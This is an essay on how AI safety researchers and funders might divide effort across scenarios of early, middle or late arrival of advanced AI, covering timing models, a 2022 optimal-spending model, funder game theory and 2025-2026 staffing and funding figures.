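"Existing effort" should also include the work others will do before the deadline, as in Cotton-Barratt's first model. The EA Forum post *Timing of existential risk mitigation* gives this as a reason to favour near-term risks, since other people can deal with distant ones when they get closer. If the 5% counts only today's work, and late AI will attract three times as much work, relative to the other scenarios, before it arrives, its ratio is again 0.6 and it becomes the worst choice of the three.

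The result is fragile in other ways too. The middle scenario would come first if late AI had a weight of 7% instead of 9%. It would also come first, with late AI last, if returns diminished as slowly as in the first row of the earlier table.

### When the ratio isn't enough

**Personal fit.** A newcomer should multiply each scenario's ratio by how productive they would be in it. Someone 20% more productive on the middle scenario than on late AI should choose the middle one, and someone three times as productive on early AI should choose early AI. Differences this large are common. In a May 2026 interview, Todd, like Delaney, argued that a senior official and a new graduate have reason to plan for different dates.

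The value of a project that helps in several scenarios is the sum of its effects in each. The three ratios add up to 3.96, so a project that is 60% as effective as specialised work in every scenario scores 2.4, compared with 1.8 for specialised work on late AI. The general project scores higher as long as it is more than about 45% as effective as specialised work in every scenario.

**Some work has to happen in sequence.** In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Ord compares some research to building a skyscraper, where workers must finish each storey before starting the next. If a theory needs four steps of two years each, eight people who start two years before the deadline will complete only one step. Somebody may therefore have to start preparing for a late scenario now, even if other work looks more valuable this year. Ord was less certain about this factor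 than about the others he considered, partly because business examples suggested a lead time of a couple of years at most.

A person who can change direction should value projects that help them decide whether to. Suppose a researcher has five years and two approaches, only one of which will work, and each is equally likely to be the one. Picking one and sticking to it gives 2.5 useful years on average. Spending the first year on an experiment that shows which approach works gives four. Someone who plans as if the arrival date of advanced AI were certain will see no value in a similar experiment about timelines.

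### Train first or start now?

In a 2014 essay, Ord advised the field to build its capacity first and do most of its specialised research later. He argued that people are "nearsighted" about distant risks, so early research may address the wrong risk or duplicate what others would have done anyway. He thought specific research done in 2014 could easily be worth less than a tenth of the same research done later. He also thought work that attracted more people or corrected the field's direction could be worth ten times as much if done early.

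This advice rested on surveys with median dates of 2040 to 2050 for roughly human-level AI, which left 25 to 35 years before most of the risk. By the same argument, someone who now expects such systems within three years should conclude nearly the opposite, because the risk is close enough to see and new recruits have little time to become useful.

Ord also accepted that some early research helps a field grow by giving it academic credibility and showing which risks are real. A reader said that people who want to do research are drawn to a field by interesting work, and that talking about research instead attracts those who like to talk about it.

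For one person, a simple version of the choice is to compare the years left before the deadline with the cost of training. If s years of training make someone m times as productive, and all years count equally, training is worthwhile when the time left is more than:

m × s / (m − 1)

A two-year degree that makes someone 40% more productive takes more than seven years, including the degree itself, to increase their total output. One that doubles their productivity takes more than four years, and one that makes them five times as productive takes more than two and a half.

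A first-year student's post, *Planning 80000 hours at the plausible end of the world*, compares two career plans under short and medium timelines. Rushing into technical research is worth 5 units if timelines are short and 2 if they are medium. Staying at university to build skills, perhaps with some work on growing the field, is worth nothing if timelines are short and 50 if they are medium. If the two scenarios are equally likely, rushing is worth 3.5 on average and staying is worth 25. Rushing is the better choice only if the student is more than about 91% confident in short timelines.

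The student says the numbers are made up, and the threshold depends heavily on one of them, the value of investing under medium timelines. If that value is 10 units instead of 50, the threshold falls to 62%, and at 4 units it falls to 29%. A student who expects training to multiply their impact by twenty-five needs some evidence for that, such as the careers of people who took the same route.

The choice is also less stark than the sum makes it look. Todd thinks people without an AI background can move into many of the relevant roles, including operations, communications and policy, within a couple of months. In an earlier forum discussion, a commenter argued that newcomers overestimate how much experience they need. A few people had made useful contributions in their first year, though most of them already knew some machine learning. The commenter added that being one of 300 researchers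 is more useful than being one of 1,500. If returns are logarithmic, it is five times as useful, which is a strong reason not to train for long while a field grows that fast.

### A spending plan from 2022

Funders face a similar choice, because money they save can grow and pay for more work later. In 2022, a group of modellers tried to find the best rate of spending on AI safety. They imagined one funder who controls all the money and wants to maximise the chance that human-level AI goes well.

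Each year the funder spends on two things. Research includes technical knowledge and skilled people. Influence is the degree of control the community has over how companies and governments develop AI. The remaining money earns a return. If M is money, R is research, r is the rate of return, and s_R and s_I are annual spending on research and influence, then:

dM/dt = rM − s_R − s_I

dR/dt = s_R^0.3 − 0.03R

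The exponent of 0.3 means that doubling a year's research spending increases that year's new research by only 23%. The 0.03 means that research goes out of date at about 3% a year. Influence follows a similar equation but fades much faster, with a half-life of under three years. It also gets more expensive as others compete for it, and the modellers guessed that it would eventually cost fifty times as much as in 2015.

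Research and influence together determine how prepared the world is, and the chance of success is a logistic function of preparedness. The model multiplies the chance of success in each year by the probability that AI arrives that year, discounts the results by 2% a year to account for other disasters, and adds them up. A computer then searches for the spending schedule with the highest total.

The table shows roughly what share of its capital the funder should have spent each year from 2022 to 2030. The write-up's figures for hard alignment differ by a few percentage points from place to place.

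| Median date for AI | Safety is easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 25% | 30% | 35% |
| 2040 | 18% | 12% | 8% |
| 2050 | 15% | 10% | 5% |

The modellers estimated that the community was spending at most 3% a year, so they concluded that it should spend more in every case. About half the money would go to research and half to influence. With a median date of 2030 and medium difficulty, the best schedule did 39% better than spending a constant 4% a year. This gain is relative, so a 10% chance of success would become about 14%.

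Difficulty has opposite effects at the top and bottom of the table, probably because of the logistic curve. If safety is hard and there is plenty of time, the funder can let its money grow until it has enough to reach the steep part of the curve, but it can't wait that long if AI is likely by 2030.

Funders sometimes do best by planning for a less likely AI arrival date. A funder whose median forecast is 2030 could still do best by saving in case AI arrives late, if success is very unlikely without decades of preparation and influence will not become too expensive. A funder whose median is 2050 could do best by spending quickly if research is a poor substitute for influence and the price of influence is rising.

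The numbers are now mainly of historical interest. The modellers started with about $4 billion for AI safety, based on an estimate that the wider effective altruism community had $32 billion. More than half of the $32 billion was the fortune of Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022. The model assumed that spending could not delay AI. The modellers thought its biggest weakness was its poor handling of research by outsiders. Some readers doubted that the field had enough good projects to fund, and one worried that much faster spending would give it a reputation for waste.

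### More than one funder

A reviewer thought the approach was largely right for someone who controls the whole budget. A funder who controls only part of it has to consider how other funders will respond, which makes the problem a game. The reviewer had modelled it as a simple game and reached different conclusions, but warned that adding realistic details quickly makes games too complicated to solve.

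For example, suppose two funders have $50 million each. The first thinks 70% of the total should go to early AI and 30% to late AI, and the second thinks the reverse. If the first funder were alone, it would divide its money 70:30. But if the second puts all its money into late AI, that scenario already has $50 million, which is more than the $30 million the first funder thinks it should get, so the first should put everything into early AI. The second funder can reason the same way. Each ends up spending everything on one scenario, although neither is certain which will happen.

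Now suppose the second funder moves $30 million to early AI. The first funder will respond by moving $10 million to late AI, so early AI gains only $20 million. A funder who ignores such responses will overestimate the effect of its own grants.

One of the modellers defended the single-funder assumption by arguing that people in the AI safety community share a goal and that their work does not change AI companies' behaviour much. The reviewer had also found errors in the equations serious enough to make the figures unreliable. The modeller replied that one of these errors did not affect the main results, because it was in the part about spending after a last-minute warning that AI was close, and the main results assumed no such spending.

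### What the field does now

Nobody appears to have published figures on how the field divides its people or money among scenarios where AI arrives early, midway or late, or among levels of difficulty. The existing figures are by research area and by funder, so it is hard to check the suspicion in *Broad Timelines* that the field undervalues slow projects.

A 2025 count found about 600 people working full-time on technical AI safety and 500 on policy, advocacy and other non-technical work, up from about 300 and 100 in 2022. Adding up its entries for technical work gives roughly a fifth on interpretability, a sixth on testing models, and 2% on theory, including the mathematics of goal-directed agents. This small share for theory may mean few people are preparing for advanced AI to arrive late, since theory usually takes a long time to produce useful results.

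The count puts a third of the technical staff in a miscellaneous category and all 40 of the Anthropic safety researchers it includes under interpretability. It also includes one organisation twice and leaves out many academics and Chinese groups. Even an accurate count by research area wouldn't settle the question, because interpretability could be useful at any date.

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) has figures for money, some of which may count the same grant twice. These are the six largest funders by expected giving in 2026:

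| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Main interests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion | Technical safety, security, policy, training |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million | Biological and cyber defence, model safety, effects on young people |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million | Advising large donors |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million | Misuse, AI welfare, cooperation between AI systems |
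| Astralis Foundation | Not given | $100 million | Safety and governance in Asia and Europe |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million | Extinction risk, including ways to restrict AI |

Coefficient Giving accounts for more than half of the expected total for 2026, so its view of timelines matters a lot. It writes in *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) that one team, started in 2025, works out what to do if transformative AI arrives within a few years, while its other AI teams each cover a theme and hedge across timelines. The post gives no funding figure for either approach.

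However, Coefficient Giving is expected to spend more than $1 billion on technical safety, security and training in 2026, about six times the $168 million it spent in 2024. One reason for the increase is that transformative AI may come sooner than many experts had thought. Another is that organisations need time to hire and expand, so money they receive today is worth more to them than money in two years. The 2022 model left out this second reason because it was built on the assumption that the speed of scaling up doesn't affect returns.

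Money may no longer be the main limit. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a 2026 recruitment post for Coefficient Giving, says dozens of philanthropists hope to spend tens of billions of dollars on AI safety and governance in the next several years, but very few people can find and check projects for them. According to the post, a new grantmaker is expected to move more than $30 million in the first year. At the earlier estimate of $80,000 per researcher, $30 million would pay for 375 researcher-years.

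A recruiter has reason to make the job sound important, and other grantmakers might have funded many of the same projects a little later. Even so, a grantmaker who redirects a tenth of that money to a neglected scenario adds about 37 researcher-years to it, far more than a researcher adds by choosing to work on it.
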